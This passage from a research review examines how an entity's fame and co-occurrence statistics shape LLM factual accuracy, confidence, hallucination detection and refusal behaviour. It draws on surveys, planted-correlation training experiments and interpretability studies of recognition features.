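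They also found that, among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models did better when the count was large relative to the subject's popularity. This resembles the case of the obscure botanist whose birthplace appears on every web page about them. The result is hard to reconcile with a positive partial correlation for the subject's popularity, unless counts still differed within each group of "similar" counts.

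### Precision and recall in newer models

*Beyond Questions* asks a model for all the facts it knows about an entity, and so doesn't depend on which question a researcher happens to choose. A second model checks the resulting statements against Wikipedia and up to twenty web pages. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. *Recall* is the share of the statements in the sources that the model's output covers. In June 2026, its authors tested three models on 200 entities from each of three popularity bands:

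| Wikidata statements about the entity | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | Llama 4 Scout precision | Llama 4 Scout recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 76% | 24% | 51% | 26% | 51% | 8% |
| 20 to 49 | 75% | 29% | 51% | 28% | 53% | 6% |
| 50 or more | 79% | 39% | 63% | 36% | 54% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 produces many more of the known facts about popular entities than about less popular ones, but its statements about popular entities are only slightly more reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 improves on both measures as popularity rises, mostly in the top popularity band. Llama 4 Scout produces so few of the known facts in any band that popularity makes little difference.

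The prompt may account for part of the rise in recall. It tells the model that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. When the researchers varied these numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall moved between about 21% and 27%. That range is smaller than the 15-point difference between the top and bottom bands, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

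The bottom band also leaves out the most obscure entities, because the benchmark admits only those with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. An unsupported statement may still be true. In the main experiment, with twenty models, the sources contradicted 11.5% of the statements checked and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. If the sources contain less information about obscure entities, measured precision will be lower for those entities even when the model is right.

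Recall depends on how readily a model answers as well as on which facts it has learned. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% when it was allowed to reason more, largely because it left 15 of 500 entities blank instead of 90 and wrote about twice as many statements for each.

### How often models guess

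*Beyond Questions* also asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout for facts about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait. The models were told to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know, but GPT-5.4 still made statements about 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

Some of the invented names, such as iPhone 19 Pro, contain a famous name and others don't. The figures don't separate the two groups, so they don't show what prompts the guesses. Any overall rate of guessing has the same limitation. Suppose a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly, half of them about famous entities, and guesses on 50. It might guess on 25 from each half, or on every question about a famous entity and none about an obscure one. The rate is 50% either way, but only the second pattern would suggest that the model treats a familiar name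 as a reason to answer.

### Wrong answers and the confidence behind them

Ni and colleagues report that when models are wrong, their answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but the evidence is uneven. In the five open models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 48% to 64% of errors about films and 44% to 60% of errors about songs. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, the figure would be about 50%, so these results show only a weak tendency towards more popular answers.

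The tendency is much stronger for basketball players' birthplaces, at 69% to 79%. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had articles in 186 languages, while the median correct city had articles in 75. It also kept naming the same few cities. But more players come from large cities, so a large city is also a sensible guess. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on films, where the median director it wrongly named had articles in 5 languages and the median correct director had articles in 21.

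Confidence here means the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. It was often far too high. For example, Qwen2.5-32B got 18.5% of the song questions right with an average confidence of 0.84. The table gives partial correlations with confidence among wrong answers only. Each correlation controls for the other two variables listed, and the ranges show the variation across models.

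| Variable | Films (6 models) | Songs (6 models) | Birthplaces (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of the subject and the wrong answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

On questions about films and songs, models are more confident in a wrong answer when it is associated with the subject, such as a film's producer when the question asks for its director. The fame of the entity in the question, which is what the shortcut usually refers to, is almost unrelated to confidence on these questions. Fame is weakly related to confidence on questions about birthplaces, where players and cities seldom appear together and co-occurrence therefore provides little information.

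Ni and colleagues don't control for question difficulty or the spelling of the answer. Spelling matters because the later tokens of a well-known name are easy to predict from its first token, whatever the question, so some of the link between an answer's popularity and the model's confidence may come from how they measure confidence.

A model's answers also seem harder to change when they concern familiar entities. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) put short statements, some of them false, before a question and measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted. In one model from the Pythia family, the probabilities shifted less for entities that appeared more often in the training data. This is reasonable only if the model has learned more about those entities, and not just their names.

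Ni and colleagues also tested a real version of the invented detector that uses only fame. They predicted whether each answer was right from the subject's popularity alone, and were correct 70% of the time on films, 68% on songs and 55% on birthplaces. These figures somewhat overstate how much fame helps, because always giving the more common verdict would have scored roughly 58% on films, judging by the counts of right and wrong answers. The model's own confidence was a better predictor, at 82% on films, 81% on songs and 69% on birthplaces. Adding popularity to confidence gained about one percentage point on films and songs and almost nothing on birthplaces. Either fame has little to add for these models, or their confidence already reflects it.

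Adding co-occurrence helped much more, raising the score on films from 82% to 90%. But a film and its real director appear together in many articles, so checking for co-occurrence is close to looking up the answer. This makes it useful for catching errors but weak evidence about the effect of fame.

### A task with almost no link to frequency

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. They counted a code as a hallucination if it didn't exist in the current US edition. By that definition, between 14% and 19% of the codes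 were hallucinations. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was −0.04, which would explain less than 0.2% of the variation.

This contradicts PopQA less directly than it seems. Born and colleagues counted how often concepts occur in 100,000 discharge summaries, which shows what doctors write about, not how often a model has seen the code. The phrases that drew the most invented codes included MCV and MCH, which are routine blood measurements. A model can know such an abbreviation well without having learned its code. Counting the codes themselves in training data might have given a different result.

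The definition of a hallucination is also narrow. With the phrases supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time and a non-existent one 14% of the time, so the remaining 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. The frequency analysis doesn't count those as hallucinations, although they are the closest equivalent of naming the wrong director. The reported correlation is also a linear one, and it can miss a relationship when a few concepts are vastly more common than the rest. (All the authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, though that has no obvious bearing on this result.)

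The study shows that familiarity with a term helps little when the task requires a detail that seldom appears with it. Born and colleagues found a slightly stronger link, at 0.09, with how specialised a concept is, and suggest that general codes are more common in training data.

### Answers a model can guess

A model can answer a survey question correctly without having learned the fact. The PopQA researchers found that models did well on questions about an entity's country or sport whether or not the entity was popular, probably because names give clues and there are few likely answers. For questions about colour, models often gave a common colour, such as red. Answers to questions about directors, authors and occupations are harder to guess. Accuracy on these questions was low, and in the larger models it rose strongly with popularity. Average accuracy across all question types therefore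 depends on how many guessable questions the set contains.

Fame can also make an answer easier to guess. The films whose directors GPT-3.5 identified correctly were more popular than those it got wrong, and so were their directors. A model that named a well-known director whenever it was unsure would be right more often about famous films, even when it recalled nothing about them.

Comparing questions of a single type removes some of these problems, but not all. In the questions about capitals in EntityQuestions, an older question set, many of the least popular places have the answer in their names. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. As a result, accuracy on these questions is high for the least popular places, falls in the middle and rises again for the most popular. The overall correlation between accuracy and popularity was negative, whereas it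 was positive and fairly strong for the same type of question in PopQA. The PopQA paper notes that the sign depends on which half of the popularity range supplies most of the questions.

The questions about capitals also make it harder to separate fame from knowledge. A model that answers "Marseille" may know nothing about the canton, but a survey would count the answer as a known fact about an obscure entity. A balanced test set needs known facts about obscure entities, and these are scarce, so a few guessable questions can make up a large share of them.

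## Experiments that plant a false correlation in training data

An experiment that plants a correlation in training data can show which feature of the data caused a model's mistakes, which surveys can't do because they don't vary the training data. Researchers invent a population, decide how strongly part of a name predicts a fact about the person, and train models on text about these people. If they change only the strength of that link, any systematic change in the models' errors comes from the link.

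### A world where surnames give clues

Wang and colleagues, whose kernel theorem predicts false confidence about unseen people, planted a correlation between surnames and attributes to test hallucination detectors. They generated 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Each full name combines a first name, middle name and surname drawn at random from separate lists. A hidden table pairs each surname with one value of an attribute, such as one birth city. Each person gets the table's value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise, so the surname carries no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1.

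Of the 20,000 people, 10,000 appear in the pretraining text, in 50 differently worded passages each, and the rest never do. The models went through this text four times, so they processed about 200 passages for each person in it. Of these 10,000 people, 5,000 also appear in the fine-tuning data, which teaches the models to answer questions and contains 30 question-and-answer pairs per person. The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

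To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and gave each a double with the same first name and surname but a different middle name. The doubles appeared nowhere in training. The model answered a question about each person's birthplace, and the detector had to tell the originals from the doubles. A detector can't pass this test by noticing an unfamiliar surname, because each double shares the original's surname.

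The scoring counts every answer about a double as a hallucination. But if the doubles' birthplaces were assigned by the same rule, an answer based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The test therefore measures whether a detector can tell that a person was in the model's training data, which is slightly different from detecting false answers. A detector that recognised full names perfectly would get every case right.

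### Five detectors and one decline

Three of the detectors use the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the model found a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A value of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. *Logit entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *Window entropy* measures this within a short stretch of text, which makes brief uncertainty easier to detect.

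The other two detectors use the model's internals. The *attention score* summarises how strongly the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, link the tokens of the text. The linear *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations.

The main measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. Wang and colleagues plot AUROC as curves and don't tabulate the values. Some detectors do well at ρ = 0, but by ρ = 0.9 all have declined and most have become unreliable. Accuracy also falls, as does the share of hallucinations caught when false alarms are limited to 5% of true answers. Over the same range, the models' answers about unseen people increasingly match the hidden table, which is direct evidence that they are using the surname.

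A small calculation shows why probability-based detectors have trouble. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities, each a single token, and a model has perfectly learned the link between surnames and cities. The table gives the model's best prediction for a person who is not in its training data.

| ρ | Probability of the city the surname suggests | Perplexity of that answer | Entropy (nats) | Exceptions among 10,000 known people |
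|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 200 | 5.3 | 9,950 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4,975 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 995 |

Perplexity is close to 1 and entropy close to 0 for a person whose birthplace the model has memorised. The gap between known and unknown people is very large at ρ = 0, but little of it remains at ρ = 0.9.

A small gap would not by itself lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If perplexity were always 1.0 for originals and 1.1 for doubles, it would separate them perfectly. The AUROC therefore fell because the scores overlap. Judging by the last column, they may overlap because the model relies on the surname for most people. At ρ = 0.9 the surname gives the right city for about 9,000 of the 10,000 known people, so the model needs to memorise only the other 1,000 or so. If it relies on the surname for everyone else, it gives the same answer with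 the same confidence for an original and a double. Those ties would contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the AUROC and the exceptions at most another 0.1, for a total between 0.45 and 0.55.

This goes further than the kernel theorem, which covers only detectors with a fixed confidence threshold, whereas AUROC covers every threshold. The decline in the probe's performance also suggests that the problem isn't confined to the model's stated probabilities. But the decline doesn't prove that the activations contain no information about whether the model has seen a person, since a more flexible classifier could find information that a linear probe misses.

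Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already pretrained on ordinary text. They continued its pretraining on a mixture of web pages and the invented biographies, which another model had rewritten in more natural language. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all 10,000 known people and tested it on 2,000 of them and 2,000 random strangers. The detectors again did badly at high ρ. So the effect doesn't depend on training from scratch on artificial data, although the model still learned the planted link from such data.

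### Teaching the models to refuse

*Refusal tuning* means fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it would get wrong. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. These questions made up 12% of the examples.

The names of the unseen people came from the same distribution as those of the known people, so the useful cue was whether the full name had appeared in pretraining. Otherwise, a model could have learned to refuse based on surnames that only the unseen people had. Real entities seldom allow a clean comparison, because the ones unfamiliar to a model tend to be obscure.

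The test used 5,000 known people who were not in the fine-tuning questions and another 5,000 unseen people. Accuracy is the share of questions about known people that the model answered correctly, and the refusal rate is the share of questions about unseen people that it declined, each averaged over the six attributes. Both accuracy and the refusal rate fell as ρ rose.

A more detailed analysis found almost no wrong answers about known people. Accuracy fell because the models answered "I don't know" about people in their training data. This loss is a side effect of the refusal training, since a model that always answered from the surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. The models refused questions about known people more often and questions about strangers less often, so they had become worse at distinguishing the two groups. A general change in caution would have moved refusals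 in the same direction for both.

Larger models did no better, from 100 million parameters up to 1 billion. The invented world contains 60,000 facts about known people, so even the smallest model has more than 1,600 parameters per fact. Lack of capacity was probably never the problem, and extra parameters don't change how well the surname predicts the answer. The result shows that size alone doesn't remove the shortcut across this range, but it is much weaker evidence about models hundreds of times larger, trained on far more varied text.

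Wang and colleagues also varied how many of the six attributes the refusal examples covered. Training the models to refuse questions about some attributes had almost no effect on refusals for the rest. If the refusal examples cover only birth cities, every training question about an employer has a real answer, so a model can fit the data by using question type as a shortcut and always answering questions about employers. This shortcut is a simpler explanation for the result than the models having no general sense of which people they know.

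A further experiment planted the correlation in the wording of questions instead of in names. During fine-tuning, questions about a person's profession used one fixed template with a probability that the researchers controlled, and otherwise a random template. Perplexity's AUROC started at almost 1.0 and collapsed as the link grew stronger, and most of the other detectors got worse too. For refusal tuning, the researchers tied the template to the attribute only in questions about unseen people. Accuracy on known people and refusals of unseen people both fell again, so the damage isn't limited to correlations with surnames.

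### From invented people to SimpleQA

Wang and colleagues then tested whether something similar happens outside the laboratory. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each question ten times and kept each model's most common answer.

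Nobody can set ρ in a real model, so they used article overlap in its place. A language model picked out the entities in the question and in the answer, and the researchers looked up which Wikipedia articles mention them. The overlap between a question entity q and an answer entity a is the Jaccard similarity:

J = (articles mentioning both q and a) / (articles mentioning q or a or both).

The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this score. As overlap rose, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the same answer more often across the ten attempts. The researchers also ran the five detectors from the main experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose internals are open. All five detectors got worse as overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

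A model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps with the wrong answer about eight times as much as with the right one (0.0785 against 0.0099), while Adve's name hardly overlaps with either (0.0006 and 0.0002). The job description, rather than Adve's fame, probably caused the error.

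The overlap score is a rough substitute for ρ because it doesn't separate false associations from true ones. If an obscure botanist appears in five articles, four of which name a birthplace that appears nowhere else, the overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. The association is strong because it is correct, and a model that follows it will be confident and right. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap makes models more confident even when they are wrong, but they describe the averages as covering the models' responses in general, which include right answers. In their survey, Ni and colleagues found a similar link among wrong answers alone, which is better evidence on this point.

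Overlap also doesn't measure fame. A famous name tends to lower it, because the name's many articles increase the denominator. If a celebrity appears in 10,000 articles, and the answer appears in 100 of them and nowhere else, the overlap is only 0.01, far below the botanist's.

The effect could also be weaker on the questions people ordinarily ask, because Wei and colleagues collected SimpleQA adversarially against GPT-4's responses. This favours questions that are hard for language models and may favour those where an obvious association misleads. Wang and colleagues chose SimpleQA partly for its broad coverage, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version, found that the original questions come from a narrow range of source documents. Wikipedia is still a sensible place to count articles, since *HalluLens* (2025) reports that it is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

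### Planting frequency instead of a surname

The larger gap between this work and the problem of fame is that the main experiment uses a surname as the shortcut. Every known person in the invented world appears equally often, so fame doesn't vary among them. The experiment shows that a planted correlation can defeat detectors and refusal tuning, but we can only infer by analogy that fame does the same.

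Other researchers have planted differences in frequency, which are closer to differences in familiarity. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, arranged in pairs of groups. The two groups in a pair share a long phrase and differ in a short part that determines the right answer. One group has more examples than the other, by a ratio P that ranges from 2:1 to 100:1. The error they studied is giving the common group's answer to a prompt from the rare group. A similar error in ordinary language is naming Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

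The rate of such errors, divided by the rate at which the model gets the common group right, followed

R(P) = α × log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the relative error rate. The shared phrase points to the common answer in a share p = P/(1 + P) of the examples, so log P equals log(p/(1−p)), the weight that the ideal predictor gave to fame. Within the range tested, errors rose in a straight line with the weight that the shortcut deserves on the training data.

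All the training statements were true, so false text isn't needed to produce these errors. The errors became more common as model size increased from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. An earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same pattern in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found no change with model size, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

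*When the Wrong Key Wins* varied how often the people in 50 invented pairs appeared alongside an institution, using five levels of imbalance. It measured how far the imbalance shifted a model's preference between the two names, in average log-probability per token. The shift rose from 0.03 with no imbalance to 0.23 at the maximum in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, and from almost zero to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. That the effect grew with the imbalance in all three models is good evidence that the imbalance caused it, but the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the model.

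None of these experiments separates how often a person is mentioned from whether the training data states the fact in question, though the two usually go together for famous people. An experiment could separate them by varying how many passages mention an invented person and, independently, whether any of those passages gives the person's birthplace. Some people would appear in hundreds of passages that never mention where they were born, and others in a handful that always do. If detectors rated answers about the first group as more reliable than answers about the second, the cause would have to be familiarity with the name.

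## What a model's internal activations record: familiarity or truth

Researchers can also look for familiarity directly in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token as text passes through its layers. Wang and colleagues' theorem left open whether a model has a signal of having encountered a person before, separate from its confidence in any answer. Models do have such a signal, and it can influence whether they answer or refuse. It is much less clear that their activations also record whether an answer is true. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because this research requires access to activations.

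### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a recognition signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

These labels measure knowledge rather than fame, but they apply to an entity as a whole. Maradona would count as known even if the next question were about his primary school teacher. The entities a model knows several facts about are also mostly the familiar ones, so the labels can't show whether a signal responds to knowledge or familiarity.

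To find the signal, Ferrando and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Here x is the activations at one token, each dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is how active that direction is (usually zero), and b is a constant. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*.

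They scored each feature by taking the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown ones. To avoid choosing a feature specific to one type of entity, such as films, they picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

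The next step was *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

In the chat version of the two-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and also refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Preventing the model from writing to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. Effects were weaker in the two larger models tested. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations, so the experiment shows that these directions can change the model's responses, but not how much they normally do.

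Ferrando and colleagues also traced how recognition affects the recall of facts:

1. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token.
2. In the middle layers, the recognition features become active at that token.
3. Later attention heads extract facts from the same token, such as a film's director, and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Adding the unknown-entity direction reduces the later heads' attention to the name, even for known entities. Adding the known-entity direction has the opposite effect. Recognition therefore seems to influence how much the model uses its stored information about a name.

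The dictionary of directions came from the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, yet the directions still changed the chat model's refusals. Fine-tuning probably repurposed an existing recognition signal.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, a similar signal acts on a refusal that is on by default:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
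2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the push towards refusal. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find such a person.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions mostly support this account. When the model is asked about Batkin, activating the "known answer" features makes it name an apparently random sport. When it is asked about Jordan, suppressing those features sometimes produces an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features isn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions have to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. So the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

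The same circuit can also fail. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features are active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model refuse. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model responds without any intervention that it can't confidently name a paper.

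Here the problem with Maradona's teacher occurs in a real model. The name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model doesn't have the answer. A single example shows that familiarity can cause this error, but not how often it does.

### Wrong answers that draw on real associations

The answer about Karpathy was wrong but not arbitrary, since it matched a deep-learning researcher with a deep-learning paper. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls such an error an *associated hallucination*, a false answer that draws on what the model has learned about the entity. An example is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to. An *unassociated hallucination* doesn't draw on anything learned about the entity. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might name Portland as her birthplace because it is a plausible city.

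To separate the two, the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They measured how much each answer depended on the person's name. First they recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, P. Then they blocked attention to the tokens of the name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on them, and recorded the new probabilities, Q. They compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

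JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The divergence is zero when blocking the name makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The researchers took the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold. A wrong answer above it counted as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as unassociated. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B, with popularity measured by monthly page views:

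| Type of answer | Number | Share of all answers | Share in the least popular band | Share in the most popular band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 60% | 94% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations, like correct answers, are most common for the most popular people. They make up about 1% of errors on the least popular people and 29% on the most popular, so most errors are unassociated even for the most popular people.

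The threshold is fairly strict. To count as associated, a wrong answer must depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers would presumably fail that test. Some of the "unassociated" errors may therefore draw on weaker associations.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers then tested how well five signals separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. For each kind, they trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations and tested on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. The table gives the average AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

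| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model's answer, but they detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do. A probe's high score on these errors is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth. Page views detect associated hallucinations no better than chance.

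An overall score would hide this failure. For a fixed signal, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common they are. Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, so page views would score about

0.16 × 0.48 + 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.81

on the errors in their natural proportions.

The probability of the answer does no better than page views. LLaMA-3-8B assigns about the same probability to its associated hallucinations as to its correct answers, so these *high-certainty hallucinations* are hard to detect by looking for low probability. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether its answers are consistent helps a little, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated hallucinations, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. The researchers found the same divide with refusal tuning.

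A probe can easily find unassociated hallucinations because their activations form a compact group, but associated hallucinations are mixed in with the correct answers. When the model has little information about a person, the wording of the question largely determines the activations at the last token, so they stay similar from one person to the next. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) is about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. It is about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, because information specific to each person has moved the activations apart.

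### How much follows from the labels

Some of these results are partly circular. The researchers used attention to the name to define the two kinds of hallucination, so associated ones should depend heavily on that attention. The researchers acknowledge this and offer a separate check. They corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, layer by layer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Both corruptions strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

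The check is useful but only partly independent, because corrupting the activations at a name and blocking attention to it both remove information about the person. An answer that is sensitive to one intervention will probably be sensitive to the other.

The labelling also tends to class confident errors as associated hallucinations. An error counts as associated only if hiding the person's name changes the model's prediction a lot, which is more likely when the model strongly favours one answer. If the model has learned nothing about the person and spreads its probability thinly over many possible fathers, hiding the name changes little, and the error counts as unassociated. This makes it less surprising that the answer's probability fails to detect associated hallucinations.

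Page views are measured outside the model, so their link with associated hallucinations is harder to dismiss. The labels also did not guarantee that so many errors would cross the threshold, or that a probe trained specifically to detect these errors would reach only 0.69.

That 0.69 is also some evidence of a signal beyond fame. Page views are useless in this comparison, yet the probe is clearly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. The extra information may concern truth, but it could also come from the type of question. For example, if the model gets parents wrong more often than spouses, a probe could improve its score just by detecting which one a question asks about.

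### Familiarity without reliability in Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* measures familiarity without training a probe. It looks at how widely the activity in a layer is spread over its neurons, which it calls *dispersion*. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and one measure of concentration is

IPR = Σ pᵢ².

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.1 if ten neurons share it equally. A second measure, the entropy of the neurons' shares, rises as activity spreads out.

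The study tested four Polish Bielik models, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked who or what the entity was, and the study took its measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Invented names may be unusual in ways unrelated to familiarity, so the comparison between famous and obscure real athletes is more informative, and its AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

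These figures come from choosing the best layer for a small number of names. When the names were shuffled between groups, the same search reached about 0.7 in one trial out of twenty, so 0.7 is a better baseline than 0.5. Dispersion scores well above 0.7 when the comparison involves famous names.

The models could recognise a name without describing the person accurately. The recognition signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, but that model described 6 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The larger models described 16, 24 and 33 correctly, in order of size. Under a stricter standard, the four counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. The models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements.

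If dispersion measured reliability, it should separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. In the largest model, dispersion scored 0.68 on this test, slightly below the 0.70 for the entropy of the model's first answer token. A trained probe reached 0.93, but the model got only nine athletes wrong. In the smallest model, which had a more even split of 23 and 19, the probe scored 0.58. These samples are too small to show whether a reliability signal is absent or just hard to find.

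*Semantic entropy* seems to do better, but its test was easier than the one for dispersion. To compute it, researchers put the same question to the model several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they vary. It separated correct from wrong answers at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Dispersion was tested on errors among famous athletes only, while this test included all 126 athletes. Two thirds of them were obscure or invented, and nearly any answer about those would be wrong, so a detector of familiarity would also do well.

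### Does familiarity predict errors beyond fame?

Brzezinka, who also wrote the Bielik study, then extended the work to twelve models and a wider range of popularity. The familiarity score in this study came from a probe trained to tell well-known names from invented ones.

One result suggests that exposure shapes this score. Two of the models, called PLLuM, are multilingual models with further training on Polish text. After that training, the correlation between the score and Polish page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The training changed more than exposure to these names, but it left each model's architecture and size the same.

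The score also seems to reflect more than fame. It still helped to predict wrong answers after Brzezinka controlled for page views, which measure fame, and for entity type (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B).

But this control is imperfect, like those of Ni and colleagues. A score that tracks a model's real exposure more closely than page views do would pass the test even if it contained no information about truth. The result for Qwen3-14B also depends on few successes, because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities. Brzezinka treats the question as open in one part of the paper but cites these tests as evidence elsewhere.

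### When a model recognises a name but doesn't act on it

A model can carry a clear familiarity signal without using it to decide whether to answer. The Bielik models gave 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist. They refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompt, refused all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

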